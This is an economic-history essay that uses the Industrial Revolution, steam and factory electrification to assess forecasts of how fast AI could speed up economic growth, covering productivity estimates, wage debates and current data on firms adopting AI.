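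Clark's own productivity series differs far more. He calculates productivity from a weighted average of wages, rents and returns on capital, and finds it no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues put it 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. Robert Allen, who calculated it for farming alone, found a rise of 162 per cent. In 2016 Clark corrected a mistake in his 2010 series that had created a false drop of about 22 per cent between 1540 and 1550. Most of the remaining gap comes from rents and the weight each side gives to land. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fall by 32 per cent in Clark's 2010 series but rise by 45 per cent in his 2016 series, which is a good reason not to rely on early rents. Bouscasse and colleagues don't use rents before 1760.

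The weight on land is harder to defend. In the version of the model that Bouscasse and colleagues fit, each input's effect on output should equal its share of income, which would make labour's share 23 per cent before 1760 and 36 per cent in 1860. Crafts, using Allen's data, puts labour's share at about 56 per cent in 1800. Bouscasse and colleagues note that land's true share would be lower than their figure if land and labour can't easily replace each other. But they don't fit a more general model that allows for this to the period after 1760, because it becomes complicated when the role of land is changing. If they have overstated land's importance at the start, they may also have overstated how much of the later speed-up came from its decline.

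The study also leaves the conflict with Broadberry's long series partly open. Population can explain why income rose after the plagues, but not why it would be higher in the early seventeenth century than before them, since the population had recovered by then. Builders' daily wages in 1630 were no higher than in 1300. Either income per person grew steadily over those centuries through something those wages don't reflect, such as other kinds of work, or one of the series contains errors.

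### From slow to fast, in years

To use Britain as a reference case, a forecaster has to turn these estimates into a starting rate, a final rate and a length of time. In the table, the length of time runs from the middle of a slow period to the middle of a fast one, except in the last row, where it runs between the two dates at which productivity growth changes.

| Figures | Slow period | Fast period | Rise in growth rate | Years |
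|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, older estimates | 1.1 per cent a year, 1761–1800 | 2.7 per cent, 1801–1830 | 2.5-fold | 35 |
| Output, newer estimates | 0.67 per cent, 1700–1760 | 2.36 per cent, 1830–1856 | 3.5-fold | 113 |
| Output per hour, newer estimates | 0.25 per cent, 1700–1760 | 2.06 per cent, 1856–1873 | 8-fold | 135 |
| Productivity, from wages and population | 0, before 1600 | 0.5 per cent, 1810–1860 | from zero | 210 |

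The newer series starts earlier, which explains part of the difference between 35 and 113 years. It is fairer to compare how long annual output growth took to rise from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. If growth changed evenly between the midpoints of the periods, this took about 24 years in the older figures and 59 in the newer ones, more than twice as long.

These dates can't show whether the change was abrupt within a period. The older figures would look the same if growth had jumped overnight in 1800. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed their later shift at 1810, so their model also can't show how sudden it was, and it would represent even a smooth rise as steps.

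The eightfold rise in the growth of output per hour depends on ending the comparison at a peak. Growth then fell to 1.06 per cent a year between 1873 and 1913. From 1856 to 1913 it averaged about 1.4 per cent, roughly five times the early eighteenth-century rate. Some countries later grew much faster than Britain ever had. West German output per hour rose by 5.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, but West Germany was catching up with the United States. AI could not speed up the leading economies in this way, because they have no more productive country to catch up with.

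A fast AI takeoff would last a few years, and Davidson's median estimate is about three. That estimate is for AI capabilities, so it is only roughly comparable with British output growth. A takeoff of that length would still be more than ten times faster than the British acceleration in the older figures and nearly forty times faster than in the newer ones.

Counting calendar years may be unfair to the fast scenarios, because the world economy already grows much faster than eighteenth-century Britain did. A forecaster who thinks change keeps pace with economic growth, as Christiano does when he counts by doublings, would shorten the British episode in proportion. On the newer figures, world growth of 3.1 per cent a year is 4.6 times the British rate of 0.67 per cent, so the 113-year episode shrinks to about 24 years and ends with growth of about 11 per cent a year. On the older figures, the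 same calculation shortens the episode from 35 years to about 12, with growth ending at about 8 per cent.

By this method, replacing Deane and Cole's figures with the modern ones doubles the length of the takeoff but also raises the final growth rate. Neither version reaches explosive growth of 30 per cent a year, and the shorter one lasts four times as long as Davidson's median. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy in three years needs reasons to think that AI will spread much faster than steam and cotton machinery did, because neither set of British figures shows a precedent for that speed.

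## What caused the Industrial Revolution, and which causes carry over to AI?

Economic historians mostly attribute the Industrial Revolution to expensive labour, the growth of knowledge, a larger population or an escape from dependence on land. These causes probably worked together, but they have different implications for AI. The escape from land best supports forecasts of explosive growth, because AI might similarly reduce the economy's dependence on human labour. Forecasters can also partly check this explanation against present-day data.

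The timing of growth also counts against the Glorious Revolution of 1688 as a cause. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that it laid the foundation for growth by limiting the Crown's power and making property more secure. But in Bouscasse and colleagues' simplest model, English productivity had already risen by 34 per cent between 1600 and 1680. The new regime may still have helped growth to continue.

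### High wages and cheap coal

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the machines of the Industrial Revolution appeared in Britain because they were profitable there first. British wages were unusually high and coal was cheap, so replacing workers with capital and energy saved more money there than elsewhere. This gave people more reason to invent and buy the machines. *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen 2018) attributes the high wages and cheap coal to the trade boom that Britain's imperial policies brought.

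Whether a machine is worth buying can depend on the wages of the workers it replaces. Suppose that each year a spinning machine costs 200 pence in interest and repairs and saves 40 days of work. If spinners earn 8 pence a day, the machine saves 320 pence and is worth buying. If they earn 4 pence, it saves only 160 pence and loses money. Allen has made this kind of calculation for the spinning jenny, the first machine used commercially to spin cotton, and has extended the argument to the power loom.

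### Were British wages really high?

Allen's evidence that London workers earned more than other Europeans came from the day rates of building workers. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, went back to the building records and found that these rates were prices contractors charged their clients, not wages. Large contractors ran London's major building projects after the Great Fire of 1666, and their bills sometimes listed a price for each man's day of work, which historians had recorded as his pay. The contractor kept part of the money to pay for foremen and tools, and to cover the cost of waiting, since clients such as Westminster Abbey typically paid 15 to 30 months late. Stephenson estimates that such costs took 20 to 26 per cent of the bill before the contractor made any profit.

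William Kempster, a mason contractor at St Paul's Cathedral, left the only known pay books of this kind. The table compares pay at St Paul's with the London wage series that Allen used.

| London, 1700–1708 | Standard series, pence a day | Actual pay at St Paul's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftsmen | 33 | 26 | −21 per cent |
| Labourers | 25 | 17 | −32 per cent |

The standard series combines rates from several sites, so this comparison may overstate the contractors' cut. At St Paul's itself, Kempster charged 30 pence a day for a mason and paid a median of 26, or 13 per cent less. But Richard Jennings, a carpenter contractor there, admitted charging 15 shillings a week for men who got 11 on average, or 27 per cent less.

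Stephenson concludes that London wages were 20 to 30 per cent below the usual estimates, which would put them below Amsterdam's and, until 1780, little above those elsewhere in north-western Europe. Allen disputed this. In *Mistaken wages*, Stephenson (2019) replied that Allen's use of piece rates was a significant point but not enough to uphold the high-wage thesis, and that English wages were no higher than those elsewhere in Europe.

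The economic history blogger pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, points out that workers' pay alone does not show what labour cost firms. An employer choosing between workers and a machine has to count supervision and tools as well as wages, and the contractors' charges included some of these costs. But employers in Amsterdam had these costs too, so a fair comparison needs the same kind of figure for both cities. Pseudoerasmus also raises a separate problem for Allen's theory, that Scotland industrialised at almost the same time as England despite having different wages.

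Builders' pay is only a rough guide to the profitability of the jenny, which replaced women who spun by hand. The economic historians Humphries and Schneider compiled the first long-run series of these women's wages and found that they were low. Allen agrees that spinners earned little, but argues that most worked part-time. He had assumed that a good spinner earned 8 pence for a full day, and that the typical spinner worked 40 per cent of full time, averaging 3.2 pence. The buyer of a machine cares about the price of the labour it saves, but many of Humphries and Schneider's records do not show how long the women worked. Other records come from spinning schools and poor relief, where women spun 1 to 3 pounds of yarn a week, compared with more than 10 pounds in the one commercial business in that group.

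Allen's own figures have a weakness too. In 1760 it cost 9 pence to have a pound of cotton spun. Allen divides this by the 8.3 pence a day that women earned as servants on annual contracts, and concludes that spinning a pound took about 1.1 days. This assumes that spinners earned as much per day as servants, which is part of the dispute. Allen defends the assumption with Daniel Defoe's 1724 report that farmers' wives could not find dairymaids because young women could earn more by spinning. In *Losing the thread*, Humphries and Schneider reply that Allen's account of spinners' work is ahistorical, and that a larger set of records confirms their original finding.

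Jane Humphries has also challenged the usual practice of estimating annual incomes by multiplying a day wage by 250. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and added the estimated value of their board and lodging. They found that incomes began to grow in the late sixteenth century. To earn as much as these men, a day labourer would have needed to work fewer than 150 days a year in the Middle Ages and well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

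This finding gives Allen only limited support. If families earned more because they worked more days, they had more to spend, but a day's labour cost employers no more than before. The long working year is also uncertain. Stephenson's *Looking for work?* finds that London builders worked far fewer days than historians had assumed. A longer working year is also hard to reconcile with lower day wages. If day wages were a fifth lower, a labourer who needed 300 days to match an annual worker's income would have needed 375. However, Humphries and Weisdorf use farm wages, so Stephenson's correction may not apply to their estimates.

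The claim that British workers were unusually well paid is now in serious doubt, but other parts of Allen's argument survive. None of these critics disputes that coal was cheap, and the incentive to use machines depended on the price of labour relative to energy and capital. If British labour had been three times as expensive relative to coal as labour elsewhere, cutting the wage by a quarter would still leave it more than twice as expensive. Bouscasse and colleagues think Allen's theory helps explain why growth continued and why it relied on coal and saved labour. It can't explain why growth began, because Allen himself attributes the high wages of the eighteenth century to growth in the seventeenth.

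If the theory carries over to AI, companies will use AI first to replace well-paid workers, and will direct their research toward doing so. Under the theory, automation may also slow itself down. If AI lowers wages in an occupation, replacing the remaining workers saves less, just as low pay for spinners made the jenny less profitable. This would matter little if the cost of AI fell faster than wages. The theory does not imply that growth will keep accelerating, so on its own it does not support a forecast of explosive growth.

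### More knowledge and more people

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, emphasises the supply of inventions, whereas Allen emphasises the demand for them. In Mokyr's account, growth began with a culture of progress, the belief that people could improve their condition through science and reason. People then accumulated useful knowledge, meaning knowledge of nature with practical uses. The two accounts are compatible, as pseudoerasmus notes, because high wages can make a machine worth having without giving anyone the knowledge to build it.

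The spread of printing after 1450 is some evidence for Mokyr's view. The price of books fell steeply, literacy in England rose in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and cities exposed to printing grew substantially faster than similar cities. The main difficulty is that the theory is hard to test, since it gives no precise date for when growth should have started. Printing also spread across Europe, so it can't explain by itself why Britain industrialised first. Literacy and schooling rose little during the Industrial Revolution itself, which suggests that the knowledge that mattered then belonged to a fairly small group.

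This explanation is encouraging for AI, which could produce useful knowledge directly. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes AI as a new method of invention, like those that came with earlier industrial revolutions. But the history gives little reason to expect quick results. English productivity growth started about 150 years after the first printed books, and the faster growth of the nineteenth century came another two hundred years later.

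Kremer's explanation, that more people find more ideas and more ideas support more people, leads most directly to explosive growth. The second half of that loop worked slowly in England. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, they estimate, the population needed 115 to 356 years to recover half its losses, depending on whether the model allows for changes in the working year. They also find no productivity growth before 1600, whether the population was large or small. This doesn't fairly test Kremer's theory, which concerns the whole world, because England could import ideas.

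This half of the loop could run much faster with AI. A company that earns more money can buy more chips within months, if manufacturers can supply them, whereas higher wages in 1700 took decades to produce more adult workers. So even if Kremer is right about the past, the historical loop is a poor guide to how fast an AI version would run.

### Coal and the escape from land

Coal, which needed hardly any land, supplied about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700 and 92 per cent in 1850. All other sources together provided only 72 per cent more energy in 1850 than in 1700, while England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860.

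Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke tested the importance of coal by looking at where European cities grew. In 2020 they reported that being close to a coalfield explained much of city growth, but only after 1750. The coal had been there all along, so the timing suggests that people's ability to use it had changed.

In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, reducing the importance of land could raise wages substantially. When wages rise, the population grows, and the extra people eventually stop wages from rising further. The less weight land has in production, the higher wages can go before this happens. In the version of the model that allows the working year to change, if productivity grows by 6 per cent a decade and land has its pre-industrial weight, wages settle at four times the level they would have without productivity growth. With land's 1860 weight, they settle at eighteen times that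 level.

Timing is a problem for any explanation based on steam alone, because steam did little for national productivity before 1830. Coal had already replaced much of the firewood by then, so Britain's dependence on land probably began to fall with heating, well before steam engines were common. Bouscasse and colleagues infer the declining importance of land mainly from the slow rise in rents, but Britain also imported food and raw cotton, which would have held down rents at home. Some of the apparent decline may therefore reflect the use of other countries' land.

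### Is labour the new land?

According to a 2026 argument that applies this history to AI, cities and early industry grew between 1600 and 1800, but a shortage of land held them back. Around 1800, steam let producers use coal in place of land, and growth took off. On this view, labour is now the scarce input. If AI services made up most of the economy and took hardly any human work to produce, output could grow far faster than the population allows today.

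This replaces a vague analogy with two measurable quantities. One is the AI sector's share of the economy, which many people already track. The other is labour's share of the AI supply chain, meaning the part of its income that goes to workers at every stage, from software and chip factories to data centre construction and electricity generation. Estimating labour's share doesn't require guessing what AI will be able to do, but nobody seems to have made a serious attempt yet.

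Standard growth theory gives an idea of how far labour's share would have to fall. If the number of workers is constant and capital grows as fast as output, then

growth rate = TFP growth ÷ labour's share of income

This is because extra output pays for extra capital, which produces more output. Labour is the only input that does not grow, so the smaller its share of income, the less it limits growth. The table uses TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year, which gives the familiar American growth rate of 2 per cent when labour receives 60 per cent of income.

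| Labour's share of income | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 2 per cent a year |
| 30 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 12 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 4 per cent | 30 per cent |

In England, land's weight fell by nearly half in a century, from 0.54 to 0.29, which is a precedent for only the first step in the table. A similar fall in labour's share would roughly double today's growth rate, while explosive growth would require labour's share to fall fifteenfold. The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI research raises TFP growth itself, which would increase every figure in the right-hand column.

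Even the first step is disputed, because other estimates give land much less weight to begin with. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, a study of wages and profits, puts land's share of income at 22 per cent in 1770 and 10 per cent in 1860. With those figures, doubling labour and capital would have raised output by 72 per cent at the start and 87 per cent at the end. With Bouscasse and colleagues' figures, the increases are 38 and 64 per cent. Land loses about half its weight either way, but a forecaster who switched to Allen's figures would roughly halve how much the escape from land increased the effect of extra labour and capital.

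Labour's share of income in the AI supply chain would also be hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has sales of 100. It pays 15 in wages and 60 to suppliers, and keeps 25 as profit and other capital income. The suppliers pay 12 in wages, keep 28 and spend 20 on their own supplies, of which 8 goes to wages and 12 to capital. Wages along the whole chain total 35, so labour's share is 35 per cent, although the first company's payroll is only 15 per cent of its sales. If capital income is high only because chips are scarce, and competition later halves it, total income falls to 67.5 and labour's share rises to 52 per cent, although the work is the same. A low share today could therefore reflect high profits rather than little need for workers.

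The parallel with land also fails because people do a far wider range of work. Coal could replace land in one enormous use, supplying energy. Kishtainy notes that much of the economy is physical, and that AI would have to cut hair and comfort toddlers to take over all of it. As AI services get cheaper, people may also spend more of their income on services that only people can provide, such as health care. Labour's share of the whole economy could then stay high even if the AI supply chain employed hardly anyone.

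So far there is little sign that the economy is escaping its dependence on labour. Humphries and Weisdorf cite a fall in the American labour share from 65 to 60 per cent since the 1980s, and it has not fallen much in the 2020s. England's labour share fell much further, from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to under 60 per cent during early industrialisation, and then partly recovered. English growth stayed far below explosive rates throughout.

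If AI makes labour less important to the economy, as industrialisation did to land, the closest precedent for today's workers is the English landlord. In Allen's figures, land's share of income more than halved between 1770 and 1860, but landlords did not become poorer, because real rents per acre still rose slowly. Landlords could also save and invest in the new industries. Allen estimates that they saved about 14 per cent of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. Workers whose labour lost importance in the same way would therefore have much less to fall back on.

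### Why wages stalled

Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen called the earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845.

Some workers fared much worse than the averages suggest. Allen calls female spinners the first example of mass technological unemployment, and thinks the loss of their earnings was a major cause of rural poverty in the late eighteenth century. Weavers did well at first because machine spinning made yarn cheaper and raised demand for cloth, but their earnings collapsed after the power loom arrived.

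Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. The new inventions raised output only if someone paid for machines, and for houses and streets in the growing towns. Employers could hardly substitute labour for capital. Allen estimates that a 10 per cent change in their relative cost changed the ratio employers used by only about 2 per cent. Capital was therefore scarce, and the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century the supply of capital had caught up, and wages began to rise with output.

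Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the pause in wage growth to population growth and limited land. England's population grew by about 10 per cent a decade between 1740 and 1860. In the pre-industrial economy, a 1 per cent larger population lowered wages by 0.7 per cent, so at that rate population growth alone would have cut wages by about 7 per cent a decade. Productivity growth roughly offset this pressure at first, and wages then rose as land became less important.

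The two accounts overlap. When Allen runs his model without population growth, the pause in wage growth disappears, because savers no longer have to equip so many extra workers. But he notes that the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether capital or land was the scarce input.

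They also use wage series that put the pause in different decades. Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's wages, which fall slightly between 1730 and 1800 and then rise sharply. Allen uses a series based on Charles Feinstein's work, which shows no growth between 1800 and 1830. Allen also tried Clark's wages in his model and still found a pause, though with a smaller shift of income away from workers.

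Part of the gap between wages and output may come from longer working hours. Allen did not adjust for hours and says some of the productivity growth he reports may reflect harder work. In his figures, output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, while in the newer estimates that Crafts uses, output per hour grew by only 0.29 per cent. Humphries and Weisdorf find that annual incomes kept rising through these decades because people worked more days.

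The dispute over whether limited capital or limited land held back British wages matters most for workers under AI if AI is a tool that makes each person more productive. If land was the limit, as Bouscasse and colleagues argue, wages should rise fairly promptly, because rich countries no longer have fast-growing populations that depend on limited land. Wages could still stall on Allen's account, in which capital was the limit. Between 1801 and 1830, inventions raised the effective amount of labour by about 1.3 per cent a year and population growth added about 1.4 per cent, so capital had to grow by about 2.7 per cent a year to keep up. If AI raised effective labour by 2.7 per cent a year in a country with a constant workforce, capital would have to grow just as fast. But Britain invested only 6 to 11 per cent of its output in that era, and rich countries now invest about twice as much, so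 AI would probably have to raise effective labour by more than 2.7 per cent a year to cause a similar pause.

If AI can replace workers entirely, neither account gives much reason to expect wages to recover. In Allen's account, the pause in wage growth ended because new capital needed people to work with it. Investment in AI that does the work itself would instead give workers more competition. In Bouscasse and colleagues' model, such systems would act like a population boom, and wages would depend on how quickly chips, energy and land could expand to match it. England's population took more than a century to triple, but AI companies could triple the number of AI workers much faster.

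## How long did steam and electricity take to raise productivity?

Steam took about 80 years to make a large difference to British productivity, and electricity took about 40 to do the same for American factories. These two lags are the main historical support for forecasts that AI will need decades to transform the economy. But newer studies find that factories became more productive soon after switching to electricity. National productivity rose slowly mostly because so many factories took so long to switch. If that is right, forecasters should focus less on the 40-year lag and more on how quickly firms are adopting AI.

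### Steam before and after 1830

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimated how much steam added each year to growth in output per worker, to find out when it began to affect the whole economy. Steam could add to growth because firms installed more horsepower per worker and because each horsepower became cheaper.

Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year, and steam engines earned their owners about 1.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same twenty years, the falling cost of steam power saved the economy about 1.2 per cent of its output, or another 0.06 points a year. Crafts did the same calculation for railways. The table gives the results in percentage points a year.

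| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830. Most of the rise after that came from railways. Without them, steam's contribution climbs slowly to 0.14 percentage points a year, with no surge. Even with railways, it peaked at only about a third of the average growth in British output per worker between 1831 and 1873. Crafts did not measure indirect benefits, such as larger towns and factories, but he expects including them would strengthen the result, because they were negligible before 1850.

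Steam contributed little to productivity at first because Britain had so little of it. In 1830 the country had 160,000 horsepower of steam, the same as it got from water, and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power. Much of the reason was cost. A horsepower cost a Lancashire cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that later took high-pressure engines 5 pounds, and eventually 2. High pressure needed better boilers, and textile mills could not use it profitably until the 1840s.

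The length of steam's lag depends on which dates a historian picks. Crafts gives about 80 years from Watt's engine to the major impact. The published version of the paper, Crafts (2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt. Measured to the first visible rise, in 1830, the lag is about 60 years. Mines were already using older engines in 1760, so a historian could also start counting earlier.

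Steam took so long partly because it needed a better engine. That part of the delay is a poor guide to AI, which has improved far faster than steam engines did. Computers also improved quickly, and Crafts found that they and other information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, nearly twice steam's peak contribution. American methods of measuring computer prices may overstate that figure by up to 0.2 points, but it would still be well above steam's peak. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thought the real puzzle might be why anyone had expected so much of computers so soon.

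### Rebuilding factories around small motors

The economist Paul David answered Solow's joke with the history of electricity in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer". Edison's lamp dates from 1879 and the first central power stations from the early 1880s. But by 1900, according to Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machines. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations. David pointed out that the first microprocessors were only about 20 years old in 1990, so computer users had no reason to be disappointed yet.

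In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power from the shaft to each machine. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor but keeping the shaft and belts saved little money. By one estimate, energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of total production costs, so halving the energy bill would have cut costs by at most 1.5 per cent.

The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along the shaft, and could stop some for repairs while the rest kept running. Moving materials accounted for more than 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout could save a lot of labour. Getting the full benefit often meant redesigning the factory or building a new one, so an owner whose steam engine still worked had good reason to wait. Later researchers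 attribute between a quarter and half of American manufacturing's TFP growth from 1919 to 1929 to electrification.

### Decades of AI diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely heavily on this kind of history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they forecast that AI's transformative effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies have, and they count electricity as a normal technology too.

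*AI as Normal Technology* divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Early users then learn what the products are good for. In the last and slowest stage, firms, industries and sometimes laws adapt. Narayanan's slides on the paper use the electrification of factories as the historical example of this stage.

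In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. Most news about AI systems therefore doesn't count against their forecast, which makes the forecast depend more on the history of earlier technologies.

The economist Brad DeLong, whose world output series Hanson used, also expects AI's productivity effects to be slow and uneven. He writes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise around the dynamo. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* gives a similar figure for electric motors and warns that a new technology may not replace the old one right away. Railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because people still needed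 them to carry goods between the station and the farm.

### Factories close to hydropower

In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020, revised 2024), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues tested whether factories really had to wait so long for productivity gains. They used census tables for 142 industries in 134 American urban areas between 1890 and 1940, which cover between a third and half of the country's manufacturing.

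Early electricity was expensive to send over long distances, so factories near hydroelectric plants got it much more cheaply. Industries that already used a lot of power in 1890, such as flour milling and steel, went on to use the most electricity. The researchers therefore compared industries that used a lot of power with those that used little, both near hydropower and far from it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that productivity far from hydropower grew by 20 per cent in power-intensive industries and 15 per cent in light ones, a gap of 5 points. If the gap near hydropower was 16 points, the estimated effect of cheap electricity would be the extra 11 points. This comparison cancels out any advantage shared by a whole county, such as a good river for transport, or by an industry everywhere.

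The estimated effect was about 4 per cent by 1900 and 11 per cent by 1920, and it stayed at about 11 per cent until 1940. It compares an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. There was no such effect in 1880, before factories had electricity. The effect also faded for factories more than 70 kilometres from a plant, where the price advantage disappeared too.

Factories also reorganised quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected industries had more capital per worker, fewer skilled craftsmen, more production workers and a wider range of jobs. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that the need to reorganise mattered less. They point to a South Carolina cotton mill that adopted electric power in 1894 because its riverbank was too steep for ordinary water power. Its motors were at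 least six times as powerful as any General Electric had built before.

They can also explain why earlier researchers found long delays. When they ignore location and compare only power-intensive and light industries nationwide, as those researchers mostly did, no significant gain appears until 1930.

The 4 per cent gain by 1900 is the weakest part of the evidence. It depends on a map of power plants from 1912. Estimates based on a cruder list of 44 plants from 1900 were much noisier, though they still showed gains by 1920. Electricity also supplied less than a twentieth of factory power in 1900. If a factory gained 20 per cent from switching, a 4 per cent effect would require the share of electrified factories to be 20 percentage points higher in the favoured industries than in the others. That could have happened in some towns, but it seems unlikely on average.

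The effect by 1920 is also surprisingly large for an input that made up such a small part of costs. It implies that 1 per cent more electric horsepower, relative to output, raised output per worker by 1.5 per cent. Reorganisation may explain this, as Fiszbein and colleagues suggest, or power-intensive industries near waterfalls may have had some other advantage that the method misses.

### North Carolina's cotton mills

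Data on individual factories allow a more direct test, but the original returns from the American manufacturing censuses of this period have not survived. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used reports by North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing, which cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, when the share using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent.

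Damron compared the change in each mill after it electrified with the change in mills that had not switched. Output per worker rose about 10 per cent and TFP about 9 per cent. Since TFP already allows for extra machinery and power, most of the gain must have come from using them better. Electrified mills had more spindles per worker, but they did not make noticeably better cloth or run more night shifts. Damron concludes that the gain probably came from rearranging the machines.

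This method controls for permanent differences between mills, such as a better location, but not temporary ones. If a mill hired a good manager who bought electric motors and also made other improvements, the estimated effect of the motors would include the gains from those improvements.

Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more, which could easily be chance. This comparison doesn't control for permanent differences between mills. But it suggests that owners who kept their old shafts gained little from electricity, which fits David's account better than that of Fiszbein and colleagues.

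Workers shared some of the gains. The best-paid men in an electrified mill earned about 4.5 per cent more and the best-paid women about 3 per cent more, while the lowest-paid earned no more than before. In other industries, labour's share of output was about 4 percentage points lower in electrified factories, because output per worker rose faster than wages. That gap may partly reflect which factories chose to electrify. When Damron followed 1,140 of them from 1915 to 1920, output per worker rose about 25 per cent relative to factories that didn't switch, and labour's share fell 1.7 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

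Damron finds several reasons why more owners didn't electrify early despite these gains. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity, as were those with more capital. Mills that ran on water power were slow to switch, probably because their power was already cheap. New mills, which had no old equipment to replace, overwhelmingly chose electricity after 1915. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not use it. Three of those had moved into existing factories, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill.

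### A delay in adoption

A simple formula reconciles quick gains for individual factories with a slow rise in the national figures:

national gain = share of adopters × gain per adopter

Electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of American factory power in 1899, 50 per cent around 1920 and 80 per cent in 1930. Suppose switching to them immediately raises a factory's productivity by 20 per cent, a figure between Damron's estimates for cotton mills and for other industries.

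| Year | Electric share of factory power | National gain if every adopter gains 20 per cent | National gain if adopters gain 10 per cent until 1920 and 20 per cent by 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| About 1920 | 50 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1930 | 80 per cent | 16 per cent | 16 per cent |

In the third column, each factory gets its gain as soon as it adopts electricity, yet manufacturing as a whole is only 1 per cent more productive nearly two decades after the first power stations. The gain reaches 10 per cent after about 40 years. On this calculation, David's lag is roughly the time that electricity took to supply half of factory power.

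A constant gain does not fully explain the timing, though. It adds about 0.4 points a year to productivity growth between 1899 and 1920 and about 0.5 in the 1920s, but a 2002 growth-accounting study by Crafts found that electricity's sizeable contribution started only in 1920. The last column shows one way to get a surge in the 1920s. If early adopters mostly kept their old layouts and gained 10 per cent, while factories had gained 20 per cent by 1930 because owners had rebuilt them, electricity adds 0.2 points a year before 1920 and 1 point a year in the 1920s. So most of the 40-year delay was the time factories took to adopt electricity, but David was probably right that some of it was the time owners took to rebuild them.

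The three electric shares also give a measure of speed that forecasters can apply to AI. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain, but the ratio of users to non-users often grows at a steady rate throughout. For electric power this ratio was 1 to 19 in 1899, 1 to 1 around 1920 and 4 to 1 in 1930, so it grew by about 15 per cent a year in both periods.

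### How quickly firms are taking up AI

The best data on American firms' use of AI come from a Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group think tank, reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. The ratio of users to non-users therefore grew by about 65 per cent a year. At that pace, the share would rise from 5 to 50 per cent in about six years, whereas electricity's share of factory power took about 21 years to make the same rise.

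The figure then jumped, mostly because the Census Bureau changed its question. It had been asking about AI used in producing goods or services, and in November 2025 it began asking about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A forecaster who joined the two series would mistake the effect of the new wording for a burst of adoption. On the new question, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17 to 20 per cent from December 2025 to early May 2026.

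Larger firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same survey, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Firms expected the share using AI to reach 22 per cent within six months, which would continue the 65 per cent pace almost exactly. Their expectations were about right in the first half of 2025, but the share had still not passed 20 per cent by early May 2026.

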